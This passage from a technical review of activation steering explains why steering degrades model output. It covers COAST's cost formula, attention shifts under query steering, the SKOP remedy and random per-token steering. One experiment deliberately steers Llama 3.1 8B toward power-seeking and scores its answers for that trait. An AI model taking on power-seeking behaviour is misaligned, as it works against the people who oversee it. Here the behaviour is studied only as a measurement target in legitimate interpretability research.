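COAST did slightly better than plain rotation on both measures in two models and slightly worse on both in Qwen. The researchers attribute the losses to the search stopping before it reached the best state. They also report that COAST beat ordinary addition by much more, up to 20% in accuracy, but most of that gain must come from plain rotation.

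COAST's cost formula and the off-distribution account also differ on which changes are dangerous. Suppose two features usually rise and fall together, so that Σ has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. COAST's formula gives 3.6 for raising both features by 1, but only 0.4 for raising one and lowering the other, even though the second change creates a combination that is rare in ordinary text. The standard statistical measure of how unusual a change is, which uses the inverse of Σ, gives 1.1 for the first change and 10 for the second. If changes along heavily used directions and unusual combinations both cause damage, COAST would reduce the first kind of damage while increasing the second, which might be why it gains so little over rotation.

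### Attention moves to the wrong words

Attention decides which earlier words a model uses at each step. The current token has a vector called a query, every token it can read has a vector called a key, and the score for a pair is the product q·k divided by a constant. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied a kind of steering that adds a vector r to the queries. With strength λ, the score for the token with key k changes by

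λ(r·k)/√d

where d is the length of the list of numbers in the query. If the change is the same for every token, the weights stay as they were. If it differs, attention moves.

Suppose one important word has an attention score of 4 and 20 filler words have a score of 0. The important word gets 73% of the attention. If steering raises each filler word's score by 2 and leaves the important word's score unchanged, that word's share falls to 27%. A small change in many scores can draw most of the attention away from the one word the answer depends on.

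Models normally concentrate their attention on a small share of the tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, the team found that fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking, these tokens lost at least a tenth of their attention in 31% of cases, where each case is one attention head at one step.

Steered text can be fluent but wrong. One question gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip of one-fifth. The steered model replied that "the cost of the pizza is not provided". On 100 school mathematics problems, it wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11% of answers, and its accuracy fell from 75% without steering to 53%. These false claims account for at most half of the lost accuracy, so the steering must also have caused other mistakes.

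Query steering acts only by moving attention, so blocking all movement would stop the steering from having any effect. When the team removed the parts of the steering vector that affected the most variable directions among the keys, the steering largely stopped working.

Their remedy, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), blocks only shifts of attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. It runs the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and records which tokens each attention head relies on. It then finds the main directions in which the keys of important tokens differ from those of other tokens, and removes them from the steering vector. SKOP does this only in the fifth of heads where steering is most likely to shift attention in this way. On the same mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 70% and false claims of missing information fell to 1%. The answers were almost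 as power-seeking as under ordinary query steering, scoring 2.43 compared with 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 4. Without steering, they scored 1.15.

SKOP might have worked just by making the vector shorter. To check, the team split the truthfulness vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and steered the high-risk heads with each part separately. The general score is the average accuracy on common-sense and mathematics questions. The last column shows how often important tokens lost at least a tenth of their attention.

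| Vector added | Truthfulness | General score | Attention lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Part SKOP removes, made as long as the part it keeps | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced most of the gain in truthfulness and did little damage. At the same length, the part it removes raised truthfulness almost as much but cut the general score by more than half, so length alone can't explain the damage. In another comparison, the team shortened the vectors in the high-risk heads to their length under SKOP without changing their direction. Truthfulness was about the same as with SKOP, but the general score was 36.4 rather than SKOP's 62.6.

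This is the most thorough causal test of any of the explanations, but it covers a special kind of steering, which adds a vector to a query. This can affect the output only through attention, so the damage had to arise there. The experiment shows which shifts in attention cause it. Most of the methods in earlier sections add a vector to the residual stream, which changes queries, keys and MLP inputs together. The team leaves open how much of the damage from those methods comes from attention.

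Long prompts make the problem worse because they contain more unimportant words that can draw attention away from the important ones. The team hid a piece of information in a long text and steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks. With 16,000 tokens of text, the unsteered model retrieved the information 97.8% of the time. Ordinary query steering reduced this to 72.6%, and SKOP reduced it to 88.2%. The model put its answers in quotation marks 71.6% of the time with SKOP and 36.4% of the time with ordinary query steering.

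### Errors that build up

If steering produces a wrong word, that word becomes part of the text the model continues from. A repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely, so the text can get steadily worse even if the steering strength never changes.

Steering fewer tokens might slow this down. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability p. They used SAE features to make Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B less toxic, or to make their text express fear or sadness. In Llama, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them.

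For the two emotions, steering 70% of Llama's tokens gave just over 75% of the full effect, so the effect was roughly proportional to the number of tokens steered. Only the toxicity result clearly supports the researchers' conclusion that most of the steering is redundant.

Steering fewer tokens improved text quality. In Gemma, perplexity and the share of repeated three- and four-word sequences both rose steadily as more tokens were steered. All the steered models had a repetition penalty and limits on how far the hidden states could move, so the differences might be larger without these safeguards.

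It isn't clear that the improvement comes from less accumulation, because steering half as many tokens also halves the total disturbance. Suppose each steered token has a 1% chance of being a bad choice, and one bad choice doesn't make another more likely. A 200-token reply then has an 87% chance of containing at least one bad choice if every token is steered, and a 63% chance if half are. The main comparison also used the same steering strength at every p. A fairer test would compare randomly steering half the tokens with steering all of them more weakly, with both producing the same change in behaviour.

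The team also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens, with one coin flip per text to decide whether to steer it. At p = 0.5, this raised fear in Llama about half as much as random steering did. But half of those texts weren't steered, so the effect on each steered text was probably about the same as with random steering. If so, early steering can influence everything that follows, as we would expect if the wanted behaviour accumulates as well as errors.

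The restart experiments by McKenzie and colleagues give the clearest evidence that earlier text matters. An on-topic opening helped Llama 3.3 70B stay on topic even though the steering stayed the same. However, the scores measured whether the answer addressed the request, and the effect on fluency could be different.

### Where the explanations compete

Researchers have directly manipulated how typical a hidden state is, its length, and the part of a steering vector that moves attention, and each change affected how incoherent the text became. The evidence on overlapping features is mostly correlational, and no experiment has isolated the effect of accumulating fluency errors. Since several causes can operate at once, a remedy for one doesn't rule out the others.

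The kind of test a model fails can help show whether its errors accumulate as it writes or the edit disrupts each prediction directly. Aparin and Gaintseva found that strong rotation harmed MMLU scores and predictions of existing Wikipedia text. Neither test had the model continue its own writing, so accumulated errors can't explain the harm. Persona vectors often left MMLU scores almost unchanged while ruining longer replies. That pattern fits accumulation better, although a disruption too small to change a one-letter MMLU answer could also show up over hundreds of tokens without errors accumulating.

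The attention and off-distribution accounts are harder to tell apart. A steered query may be unusual, and removing the harmful directions may help because it makes the query more normal. SKOP's tests controlled for the length of the vector, but vectors of the same length can still produce more or less typical queries. One test would be to apply the diffusion correction from *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* to a steered model and measure whether attention returns to the important words. If fluency improved but attention did not return to those words, unusual states would also have to do harm in some way other than by shifting attention.

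Three practical remedies reduce the total disturbance, so they should help whichever explanation is right, and their success can't show which one is. Activation capping leaves the activations at many tokens unchanged, head-level steering changes only a few parts of a layer, and random steering skips some tokens entirely.
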